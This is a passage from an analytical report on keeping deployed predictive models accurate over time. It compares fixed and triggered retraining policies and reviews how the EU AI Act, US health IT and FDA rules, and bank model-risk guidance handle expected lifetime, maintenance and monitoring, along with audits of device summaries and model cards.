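A hospital can update a model on fixed dates or only when monitoring suggests a problem. Subasri and colleagues compared the two approaches by simulating deployment on data from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating the model when a shift was detected worked better than updating it at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days or leaving it unchanged during the pandemic.

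The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the locked model, which is very hard to believe. Because AUROC can't exceed 1, the locked model would have had to score 0.56 or less, but the model's AUROC in the diagnostic groups that the paper lists was between 0.75 and 0.87. The figure may be a misprint. The direction of the result is more credible (p = 0.007), but the study can't show whether the gain would justify the cost of updating.

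The study also compared the trigger only with fixed schedules of two months or less, so it doesn't show whether a trigger beats an annual update. The researchers tried many settings for the trigger, including how much recent data to use and how strong the evidence of a shift had to be. They appear to have chosen the best settings using the same 18 months of data on which they reported results, which would make the trigger look more effective than it is.

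Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested annual updates on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They trained a model to predict default using loans from before 2010, then compared four policies over the next nine years. Under the triggered policy, the decision each year to recalibrate, retrain or do nothing depended on how much the inputs had changed and how well the model was performing. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates.

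| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Updates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | None | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 recalibrations | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 9 retrainings | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 12 |

Retraining every year gave the best predictions. The triggered policy achieved about 62% of the improvement in AUROC for about a quarter of the cost, but yearly recalibration alone gave better calibration. So the best policy depends on whether a lender needs to rank applicants or to set interest rates that match their risk.

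Rahman and Tabassum assumed that retraining costs 5 units and recalibration costs 1. On that basis, the triggered updates should cost 7, not 12. The extra 5 is probably the cost of training the first model, which they did not count for the model that was never updated. For a bank whose risk committee must approve retrained models, retraining might cost much more than five times as much as recalibration.

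There are better reasons to doubt that a real lender would see these gains. The researchers chose the trigger's thresholds after seeing all nine years, from 23 policies that behaved differently, whereas a lender in 2010 would have had to guess. The retrained models also used the outcomes of loans issued as recently as the year before, many of which would not yet have been repaid or defaulted on. And the original model was trained only on loans from around the financial crisis, so part of the benefit of retraining may have come from using more typical data as well as newer data.

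Rahman and Tabassum put more weight on stability, meaning how little AUROC and calibration error change from year to year. The triggered policy was the most stable of the four, but with only nine years of data, the confidence intervals overlap widely. Stability is also a questionable goal by itself, because a model that performs equally badly every year would count as stable.

### Updates that introduce new errors

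In the loan experiment, recalibrating every year reduced the average calibration error but made performance less steady than it was without updates. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that their flexible method was reacting to noise in each year's data. When Subasri and colleagues trained their model for too long at each update, it fitted recent patients too closely and lost some of what it had learned from earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

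Repairing the data can also make a model perform worse. In the music streaming example, one fault left the model using increasingly old records of customers' listening. By week 12, restoring up-to-date records would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have missed more of the customers who were about to leave.

Retraining can also build the effects of earlier alerts into the next model, as the theory section described. A 2023 study of this problem by Vaid and colleagues in *Annals of Internal Medicine* found, according to a summary on Newswise, that models trained on records affected by earlier models perform worse.

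An update can cause problems even if overall accuracy stays the same. Two versions of a model that are each right for 90% of patients can disagree about as many as 20% of them, so clinicians who had learned when to distrust the old version would have to learn this again for the new one. Hospitals could measure how often the versions disagree by running both on the same patients for a few weeks while showing staff only the old version's predictions. They could then use patient outcomes to check which version was right in those cases.

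### Setting a maintenance interval in advance

A provider can set the interval between checks in advance, but it makes more sense to define it in cases than in months. Checking sensitivity after every 137 patients with the outcome would mean a check every four months at the large hospital and every three and a half years at the small clinic. With yearly checks, the large hospital would wait longer than it needs to, and the small clinic wouldn't yet have enough cases. The provider also has to allow for the time outcomes take to arrive. For example, a model that predicts death within 30 days can't be meaningfully checked two weeks after an update.

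It is much harder to predict when a model will next need repair. In the loan experiment, the triggered policy retrained only once in nine years, while in Toronto a shift appeared within weeks of the start of the pandemic. Retraining every year can be reasonable where outcomes are plentiful and new versions are easy to test, and it gave the lender the best average results. But a hospital with few cases could end up replacing a working model every year with one it doesn't have enough data to test.

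Providers can also list events that should prompt a check, such as a new records system or a change in treatment. Such a list would have prompted a check after the troponin upgrade in Toronto, which did no detectable harm, but might have missed the harmful change in doctors' ordering habits. It therefore needs to be combined with some routine monitoring of the data. Even a small clinic can count missing and late inputs every week, and in Kopanitsa's four systems these tended to rise before calibration worsened.

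Providers do not yet have a standard method to cite in their instructions. According to *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*, the US regulator, the FDA, is still developing tools to detect changes in inputs and monitor the performance of AI devices. Until such tools are available and tested, a provider that specifies a maintenance interval also needs to explain what loss of performance the check could detect and how many patients that would require.

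## What the rules require providers to write down

Article 13 of the EU AI Act is still the most direct rule on expected lifetime, and it also requires providers of high-risk systems to document "any necessary maintenance and care measures, including their frequency". High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services such as credit, as well as AI in some regulated products, including many medical devices. Providers must write this information down, but whether a hospital then checks the model, or anyone repairs it, depends on other rules.

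The same instructions must include the accuracy deployers can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For the kidney model, those circumstances would include a new laboratory method or a drug that protects the kidneys. Where appropriate, the provider must also specify the input data, which could include how many missing blood results the model can tolerate. A provider that filled in these items carefully would give a hospital much of the information it needs to decide which events should prompt a check.

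### A term from the law on physical products

The AI Act's definitions do not include "expected lifetime". The idea seems to come from older product law, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 uses it in a similar way. Under that regulation, the stresses of normal use must not degrade a device so much that it endangers anyone during the lifetime the manufacturer indicates, provided that the owner maintains it as instructed. The instructions must describe what regular maintenance the device needs and how often, and any calibration it needs over its intended lifetime. "Calibration" there means adjusting a measuring instrument, not correcting predicted probabilities.

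This works well for hardware. The maker of a hip implant can put it through millions of steps on a machine in a few months to estimate how long it will last in a patient. The kidney model's parameters don't wear out, but the hospital around it changes, and no laboratory can speed up changes in a hospital's patients and treatments. The nearest equivalent is to rerun earlier models on stored records.

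Device law also requires manufacturers to keep a device acceptably safe for its stated lifetime. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it doesn't tie that duty to the lifetime stated in the instructions.

### What the Act leaves open

Suppose the company that sells the kidney model writes, "Expected lifetime: five years. Maintenance: install updates when released." A more careful company might write that the model should work for 24 months, or until actual injuries over any six months fall outside 75% to 125% of the number predicted. It would tell the hospital to compare the two numbers every six months and pause the alert if the result is out of range. Both texts state a lifetime and some maintenance, and the wording of Article 13 does not clearly rule out the first.

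The Act doesn't specify which measure of performance defines a system's lifetime, although the choice of measure determined which of Kopanitsa's four systems appeared to last longest. Article 13 requires accuracy metrics elsewhere in the instructions, but providers don't have to use them to define the lifetime.

The Act also doesn't set a threshold, or a method for estimating when a system will cross one. The provider also has to compile technical documentation, a much longer file whose contents the European Commission's edition lists in *Annex IV*. The file has to include signed and dated test reports and explain why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate. The annex doesn't mention lifetime, however, so the provider doesn't have to justify its claim of five years. That figure appears in the file only because the file includes the instructions for use.

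The last gap is that no article requires the provider to withdraw the system, or the hospital to switch it off, when its lifetime ends. Deployers must use a system in accordance with its instructions, so if the instructions say to stop after two years, a hospital that carried on would probably be in breach. If the instructions only state the lifetime as a number, the hospital's position is much less clear.

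These gaps matter because the provider has reasons to overstate or understate the lifetime. A long lifetime makes a product easier to sell, while a short one may limit the provider's responsibilities. *Article 72*, in the Commission's edition, requires providers to monitor their systems "throughout their lifetime". If that means the lifetime stated in the instructions, a company that states two years could argue that its duty ends then, even if forty hospitals still use the model. If it means the time the system is in use, the duty lasts until the last hospital stops using it. The second reading fits the purpose of the article better, but the wording allows either.

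Harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request, could fill some of these gaps. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it complies with the part of the Act the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight, which would be a natural place to define "lifetime". But the standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, gives that delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could define the term too. Unless a standard or the guidelines do so, each provider decides what its own lifetime figure means.

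### Duties after the sale

*Article 26* requires deployers, such as the hospital, to take measures to use a high-risk system as instructed and to monitor its operation on the basis of the instructions. An instruction to compare predicted with actual injuries every six months therefore becomes a legal duty for the hospital. An instruction to "monitor performance regularly" also becomes a duty, but the hospital could meet it by doing very little. How much checking the law requires depends largely on how well the provider writes the instructions.

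Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This addresses the common problem of warnings reaching someone who can't act on them. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. The hospital could therefore be partly responsible for the missing and late laboratory results that were associated with the loss of calibration in Kopanitsa's systems.

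If a hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights beyond what is acceptable, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. This is the article's strongest requirement, but it works only if the hospital notices the problem, and the article doesn't require anyone to collect outcome labels.

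Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital that used a model to predict death within a year but deleted its logs after six months might have no predictions left to compare with the outcomes.

Article 72 requires providers themselves to collect and analyse performance data actively and systematically, in proportion to the system's risks, and to follow a written monitoring plan. The data "may be provided by deployers", but the article does not oblige a hospital, for example, to send patient outcomes to the provider. A provider whose customers won't share outcomes could end up monitoring only crashes and complaints.

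The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. Article 11 requires providers to keep this documentation up to date and to write it so that national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that assess products before sale) can judge whether the system complies. It does not require providers to show the documentation to the hospital. So a hospital may be told to check a model twice a year without learning what the provider plans to check, unless the instructions or the contract cover that.

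The provider is mainly responsible for repairs. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system no longer complies must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. For most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and education, the provider assesses its own compliance before sale and no outside body reviews the file. National authorities can ask for the file later, but several member states had yet to appoint the authorities they need as of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

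### Planned changes

Requiring a new assessment for every retrained model could discourage providers from doing the maintenance the rules demand. The Act partly avoids this by letting providers plan changes in advance. They must describe the changes in detail in the technical documentation, explain there how the system will continue to comply, and tell deployers about the changes in the instructions. Changes that the provider planned at the time of the first assessment then don't count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment.

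For example, the company could describe a yearly retraining of the kidney model on recent admissions and the tests each new version must pass before release. A hospital reading this would know that the model it validated in March may not be the one it uses in April. This is useful to know even when the update is an improvement, because two versions with the same test score can respond differently to new conditions, as the theory section showed.

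### The postponement

These requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus, published on July 24, 2026, moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. The postponement doesn't cover the chapter containing Article 72, but that article obliges providers to check compliance with the postponed requirements, so they have little to monitor until those requirements take effect.

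The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, three months before the first deadline. The stated aim is to let each provider design monitoring that suits its organisation. That may help a provider with an unusual product, but hospitals will find it harder to compare plans written in different ways.

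The exemption for older systems is a bigger problem. If a provider lawfully sells even one copy of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Suppose the company sells its first kidney model, a medical device, in July 2028. It could still sell that model in 2031 without ever stating an expected lifetime. If it retrained the model because injuries had become rarer, and authorities treated this as a significant change, it would have to comply in full. The company would therefore have an incentive not to retrain the model, even as its performance declined.

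It's unclear whether ordinary retraining would count as such a change. Recalibration alters only two numbers, so it hardly seems like a new design, but a model refitted on new data with new inputs is harder to classify. The original Act also set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which would limit the exemption for those buyers.

### Medical devices under two laws

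AI medical devices currently fall under both the AI Act and device law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed changing this as part of a wider simplification of the device rules, which *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) summarises for the European Parliament. According to *Digital Regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Commission would instead write similar requirements into device law.

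The Omnibus did not adopt that change. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, confirms that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly. But the Commission's proposal is still pending, and another law firm, Taylor Wessing, expects lawmakers to decide how the two laws fit together mainly through the revision of device law.

On December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements from the two laws. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants the Commission to draft rules tailored to AI devices. The committee also wants to exempt some updates from a complete new assessment, which would make retraining cheaper. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text.

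The Omnibus itself allows a narrower cut to the AI Act's duties. By August 2, 2027, the Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the matching duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act. That range includes Article 13. Since device law already requires a stated lifetime and a maintenance schedule, the Commission could decide that the AI Act's version of this requirement adds nothing for medical devices. That would be reasonable for a scanner's hardware, but a risk model would be left with a concept of lifetime based on physical wear. The Commission couldn't use this power to limit the monitoring duties of hospitals and providers, which are in Articles 26 and 72.

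Machinery has already moved to the arrangement proposed for medical devices. The Commission has to write AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, drawing on provisions including Article 13 and the provider's monitoring duty, but the Omnibus doesn't list Article 26 among the provisions to carry over. A factory may therefore get a document that states an AI system's expected lifetime without having the AI Act's matching duty to act on it.

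### Health records software in the United States

American rules took a more detailed approach, much of which the government is now abandoning. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health records software. Hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts in Medicare payments, so nearly every large supplier seeks certification. ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required certified software to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool that the software's developer supplied.

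Most of the attributes describe the tool at release: who developed and paid for it, what it is for, which patients it should not be used on, what data it learned from, how the developer dealt with bias, and how well it performed in tests, including tests at outside sites. Six concern what happens later:

- how, and how often, someone monitors the tool's validity
- its validity in local data
- how, and how often, someone monitors its fairness
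- its fairness in local data
- how, and how often, the developer updates it
- how often the developer corrects its performance after finding a risk to validity or fairness

This list is more useful to a hospital than a stated lifetime alone. A supplier of the kidney model would have had to describe how it monitored the model, and a blank next to "validity in local data" would have reminded the hospital that nobody had tested the model there. But developers could mark four of the six attributes as unavailable: the two on local data and the two on updates and corrections. They didn't have to supply any attributes for tools a hospital had bought from another company, although their software had to let users record those attributes.

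HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied and to keep the attributes up to date. It did not require hospitals to read the attributes, run a check or stop using a tool. It therefore regulated documentation more closely than the AI Act does, but left the decision to act on it almost entirely to hospitals.

On October 28, 2026, ONC published another rule, HTI-5, which takes effect on December 28. According to the National Law Review, it removes the source attributes, the risk management requirements and the duty to keep them current. ONC cites developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, a claim that is relevant to whether such documents work. Suppliers can still publish the attributes voluntarily, and hospitals can demand them in contracts.

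The removal matters most for tools that the FDA doesn't regulate, such as some decision support software whose recommendations a clinician can independently review. If the kidney model were one of these tools and came as part of certified records software, HTI-1 would have been the main federal rule requiring the supplier to describe how the model is maintained. Nondiscrimination law may still apply, but it isn't meant to prevent drift.

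### Change plans for AI medical devices

The FDA traditionally judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same afterwards. A manufacturer that makes a significant change generally has to submit new paperwork. This makes maintenance slow and expensive for a model that needs regular retraining.

Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the manufacturer describes in its original application the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided the device remains safe and effective.

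The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025. A plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For the kidney model, the protocol might specify which hospitals will supply new data, how the company will keep its test patients separate, and what calibration slope and AUROC a new version must reach. If a version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. Unlike an expected lifetime, the plan specifies the measure, threshold and method in advance, and a regulator reviews them.

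A plan allows the manufacturer to make changes but doesn't require it to. A company with an authorised plan for yearly retraining could leave its model untouched for five years. Plans are also optional, so a company that never intends to update its model doesn't need one.

Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 covers more of a device's life. It recommends that companies describe in their applications any plan to monitor performance after release, including how they will detect changes, find their causes and correct them. It also suggests telling users about any monitoring they need to do themselves, and gives an example of a model card. But FDA guidance isn't binding, whether draft or final, so these recommendations carry less legal weight than Article 72 will in Europe.

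US lawmakers and regulators have not decided how much monitoring to require. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Congress then told the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance after deployment. The Congressional Research Service notes that some stakeholders think existing powers are enough.

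### When a supplier changes the underlying model

Both the FDA's plans and the AI Act's planned changes depend on the manufacturer knowing what will change. The manufacturer may not know this if its device is built on another company's language model. If the supplier replaces that model, a device that summarises patients' symptoms could start to behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing, and the maker can't describe the update in advance if the supplier hasn't announced it.

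An FDA discussion paper of August 2026 on generative AI devices takes up this problem, which may soon become a practical one. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, but in March it gave one application, from a company called RecovryAI, a designation meant to speed up development and review.

Article 25 of the AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its AI model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The article doesn't specifically require notice of a new version or continued access to the old one. A careful provider would ask for both, since it otherwise can't test its system before its users receive the change. A small provider may struggle to get these terms from a large supplier.

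### Model risk guidance for banks

Guidance for US banks focused on the organisation that uses a model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. The agencies asked banks to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and its limits.

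Along with that document, the guidance called for banks to monitor models in use, compare forecasts with actual outcomes, and review each model at least once a year to see whether it was working as intended. People who had neither built the model nor depended on it were to challenge it, and they needed enough expertise to find faults and enough influence to get them fixed. Internal auditors then checked whether the whole process worked, and government examiners could inspect the results.

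A bank that bought a model was still responsible for it. It was expected to get test results from the vendor, monitor the model on its own customers and plan for what to do if the vendor stopped supporting it. Under the same expectations, the regional hospital couldn't rely on the company's file alone for the kidney model. Someone who belonged to neither the ward nor the team that installed the model would have to compare its predictions with the kidney injuries at that hospital.

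Like the AI Act, the guidance set no universal threshold for acceptable performance, and its schedule was also flexible. In October 2025 the OCC clarified that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year, and that the frequency should depend on the bank's risks and the models' complexity. That makes sense for a small lender with few defaults, and it shows that even a well-developed system of supervision doesn't produce a single interval that suits every bank.

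The AI Act partly relies on this tradition. A European financial institution that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law is treated as meeting the Act's basic monitoring duty for deployers. Most hospitals have no comparable system of independent model reviewers and examiners.

The table shows who is required or expected to do each job under each set of rules. The AI Act's requirements do not apply yet, and HTI-1's are about to end.

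| Rule | Who writes | Who reads | Who must act | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, instructions for use | Provider | Deployer | Deployer follows the instructions, monitors, and suspends use if there is a risk | National authorities; for some products, also a notified body before sale |
| AI Act, technical documentation and monitoring plan | Provider | Authorities and notified bodies | Provider monitors the system and corrects or withdraws it if it no longer complies | As above |
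| HTI-1 source attributes | Software developer | Selected users at the hospital | Developer manages risks and keeps the attributes current; hospital has no duty | ONC's certification programme |
| FDA change control plan | Manufacturer, if it chooses to have one | FDA; users learn of some changes through labelling | Manufacturer tests any change it makes under the plan, but need not make one | FDA |
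| US bank guidance of 2011 | Model developers and users in the bank, with information from vendors | Independent reviewers, managers and auditors | Bank monitors, reviews and fixes its models (expected, not a legal requirement) | Internal audit and government examiners |

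## Audits of what the documents say

Few makers of AI medical devices have used the FDA's option of getting later changes authorised in advance. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, checked 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for 43 of them, or 5.4%. They also checked whether each plan's public description covered four elements that the FDA recommends. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 90% listed the planned changes, 83% described how the manufacturer would make and test them, 74% explained how users would hear about them, and 72% assessed the changes' impact. All four elements were covered for 72% of the plans, or about 31 devices, which is 4% of the 794. The four elements don't include an expected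 lifetime or a maintenance interval.

Dabek and colleagues think low use of the plans may be a missed opportunity to improve devices. They suspect that an unidentified barrier is preventing other companies from obtaining plans, because the companies that had obtained them had very different levels of experience. But many manufacturers may have had no changes in mind. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after it goes on sale, notes that devices on the market are generally locked.

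Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many of the 751 devices without a plan later changed, and whether the changes required a new application. There is some evidence that manufacturers want to make changes. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that 20 of the 159 AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024 used the "special" version of that route, which is for changes to a company's own existing device. But those changes may not have involved the model.

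The number of plans is uncertain. Almarie and colleagues found plans in the summaries of 28 of the 168 devices they studied from 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports another 22 in radiology alone in 2025. These total 50 in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three. The difference may be partly due to the records each team used, because the FDA's database and the devices' own summaries did not match for 9 of 34 devices in the radiology review. Even by the highest count, five out of six new devices had no plan.

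The radiology review also provides the closest evidence on whether these plans would lead to maintenance. It scored the public summaries of 34 plans on eight points from FDA guidance, with an average score of 5. Most of the planned changes were retraining on new data, support for more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. But none of the summaries described continuous monitoring of performance or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. At least one still scored 8, so a summary could get the maximum score without describing either.

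The full plans may describe monitoring even where the public summaries do not. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that the FDA's public material leaves out most of what companies submit. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on the principles behind the plans, the FDA recommends that public summaries cover the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance a new version must reach and how users will be told about it. Monitoring isn't on that list, so its absence from the summaries is not surprising. A hospital reading only the summary would still not know what would make the company retrain the model.

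At least one company has used its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The retrained version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients kept out of its training data. Before release, the company also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the old one in subgroups of patients.

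### Public summaries of medical devices

The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises. A hospital could use the summary to judge whether the test patients resembled its own, but the necessary details are often missing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that only 18% of 691 summaries gave the number of study sites and only 4.5% described the demographics of the people studied. Among the summaries that gave the number of sites, the median was four.

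| Audit | Devices | Information on patient subgroups | Items scored on planned changes, monitoring or maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, cleared 1995–2023 | 8.7% | None, though they counted recalls and reported adverse events |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, listed by August 2024 | 16% by sex, 13% by age | None, though they counted recalls |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168, authorised in 2024 | Not scored | Whether there was a change plan (16.7%) |
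| Salih and colleagues | 519, cleared 2021–2025 | 25% | Monitoring, within a wider category (8.3%) |

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures than the table, 29% for sex and 23% for age, because its percentages are based on the 505 devices with a reported clinical study. The table uses all 903 devices because a hospital can't learn about subgroups from an unreported study.

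Reporting on subgroups has improved. Lin and colleagues found separate results for subgroups in 2.5% of summaries before 2021 and in 19.3% from 2021 on. Almarie and colleagues found that 43.5% of the 2024 summaries gave the sex of the people studied and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. These details describe who was in the study, not how well the device worked for each group.

None of the four audits in the table scored expected lifetime, maintenance frequency or update history, so they can't show how often manufacturers provide this information. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*. They looked for evidence of "traceability", a category that includes continuous evaluation, logging, quality control and records of where data and models came from, and found it in 43 summaries. Most of that evidence was references to technical records, version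 control and similar paperwork, so probably far fewer than 43 summaries had an actual monitoring plan.

The 8.3% also leaves out 586 of the 1,105 summaries the researchers started with, because those contained no evidence on any of their criteria. Including them lowers the share to 3.9%. The search could have missed some monitoring plans, because the keywords included "traceability" and "robustness" but not "monitoring", "drift" or "maintenance". As a check, the researchers did read summaries that contained none of the keywords. They also point out that missing evidence in a public summary doesn't prove that a manufacturer failed to do the work.

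Even a hospital that does its own monitoring needs a baseline, but Lin and colleagues found that only 24% of summaries reported sensitivity. If the hospital measures a sensitivity of 0.70 and the summary doesn't include one, it cannot tell from the summary whether the device has become worse or always performed at that level. It might find the figure in the instructions for use or ask the manufacturer.

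The age of the training data is another basic fact that manufacturers often leave out. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the documentation of 14 AI products that read medical images. The documentation gave the training data's collection period for only three products and the collection locations for five. Overall scores ranged from 6% to 61%, and the four products with no scientific publications scored lowest.

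Instructions for use may also be a better place to look for a device's lifetime than a summary written to explain why a regulator cleared the device. Japanese package inserts are similar to instructions for use. The *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined those inserts, but its checklist covered the number of cases, patient demographics, sites, equipment vendors and performance, with no item on lifetime or maintenance.

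The source attributes required by the US HTI-1 rule would suit an audit of maintenance better, because some of them cover monitoring and updates. But they appear inside the records software, not in a public database like the FDA's, so an auditor would need help from hospitals or developers to collect them. The requirement is also about to end.

The EU AI Act's requirement to state an expected lifetime doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can audit compliance with it yet. But since August 2025, the Act has required providers of new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found that only a handful had done so, and that the major providers had not. Some of them may have been within the law, because the Act gave models already on the market until August 2027.

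### Model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, usually with no regulator involved. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied the site's model cards as of October 2022. Fewer than half of its 74,970 models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify which sections developers had filled in on 32,111 cards, and found a training section on 74%, a limitations section on 17% and an evaluation section on 15%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section.

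Newer audits give very different figures for evaluation. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked 500 cards by hand and found information about evaluation on about 26% of them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports evaluation metrics on over 90% of 100 cards. The two audits probably chose different kinds of models and counted different things as evaluation, since model cards are unlikely to have improved that much within a year. Their percentages therefore can't be compared to show a trend.

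Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) made the largest recent count in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They used software to turn the available information on 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into "bills of materials", machine-readable inventories of details such as a model's data, licence and limits. Technical limitations appeared in 16.7% of the inventories, almost the same as Liang and colleagues' 17.4%.

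The software probably missed a lot, so the apparent lack of progress over four years may not be real. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse on 12 of only 18 popular cards, including one with a section specifically on intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the software extracted information could have affected their results.

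Their comparison between models is more useful because the same software processed all of them. Limitations appeared for 49% of models with both a research paper and a named dataset, compared with 7% of models with neither. The medical imaging products without publications also had the poorest documentation. Much of what users can learn about a model may therefore come from its developers' research papers. Papers can describe how a model performed in its developers' tests, but they are a poor place for maintenance information because authors seldom update them after publication.

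Liang and colleagues did not look for a maintenance section, and *AI Transparency Atlas* does not include maintenance among its 11 categories. Erfan and colleagues' inventories record a version number but have no field for a lifetime, a maintenance schedule or a monitoring plan. A developer could therefore do well in all three audits without telling users when to check the model again.

### Filled-in sections with little information

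Adding a maintenance section to the standard template would be easy, but developers could fill it in without providing anything useful. Liang and colleagues found that tools for building models had automatically written about 85% of the environmental impact sections. That may be fine for carbon emissions, which software can estimate. But if a tool wrote "retrain regularly" on every card, the completion rate for maintenance would rise without giving users any useful guidance.

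In Erfan and colleagues' study, nearly all of the inventories had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Counting completed fields would therefore have recorded a description for almost every model. The software may have inserted some of the placeholders automatically.

The same problem would affect an audit of expected lifetimes. The previous section compared two sets of instructions for the kidney model, a vague set with a five-year lifetime and a specific set with a 24-month lifetime. Both would get full marks on a checklist that covers only whether the provider stated a lifetime and some maintenance. A better checklist would also cover whether the provider stated how performance is measured, the limit, how often to check it and what to do if the system fails a check.

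Even that checklist couldn't show whether 24 months was a realistic estimate, because the auditor would need performance data from hospitals that had used the model for two years. *Model Hubs and Beyond* found only a weak positive correlation between how complete a model's card was and how well the model performed. An audit also can't show whether a document had any effect.

### Retirement dates for language models

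Companies that sell access to language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish dates for switching off older models. These dates look much more like an expected lifetime. In 2025, for example, Anthropic listed Claude Sonnet 4 as available until at least May 14, 2026, and promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Customers can easily check whether the company kept to such a date.

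A retirement date shows how long customers can use a model, but not how long it will be accurate for a particular job. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to pick out urgent cases from referral letters. If the hospital changes its criteria for urgency in March and the model retires in December, the model could sort patients wrongly for nine months while the company that provides it still supports it. The company might also retire a model that still works well for the hospital, because keeping old models running is expensive.

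Retirement also forces the hospital to switch to a model it hasn't tested. Sixty days is enough time to run old letters through the replacement and compare its answers with what doctors decided, but it is often too short for a live test. The large hospital in the earlier monitoring example needed four months to collect enough cases to detect a ten-point fall in sensitivity.

Some companies also offer a model name that always points to their latest version. A hospital that uses such a name may never have to deal with a retirement date, but the model can change without the hospital doing anything. A fixed version avoids this, but the hospital then has to plan for its retirement.

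## Evidence on whether documents change practice

No published study appears to have tested whether requiring documentation makes AI systems perform better, leads anyone to monitor them more closely, or reduces harm. The evidence is indirect and comes from small experiments with people who read documents, surveys of hospitals, a dispute over one American rule, and a similar rule for smart devices.

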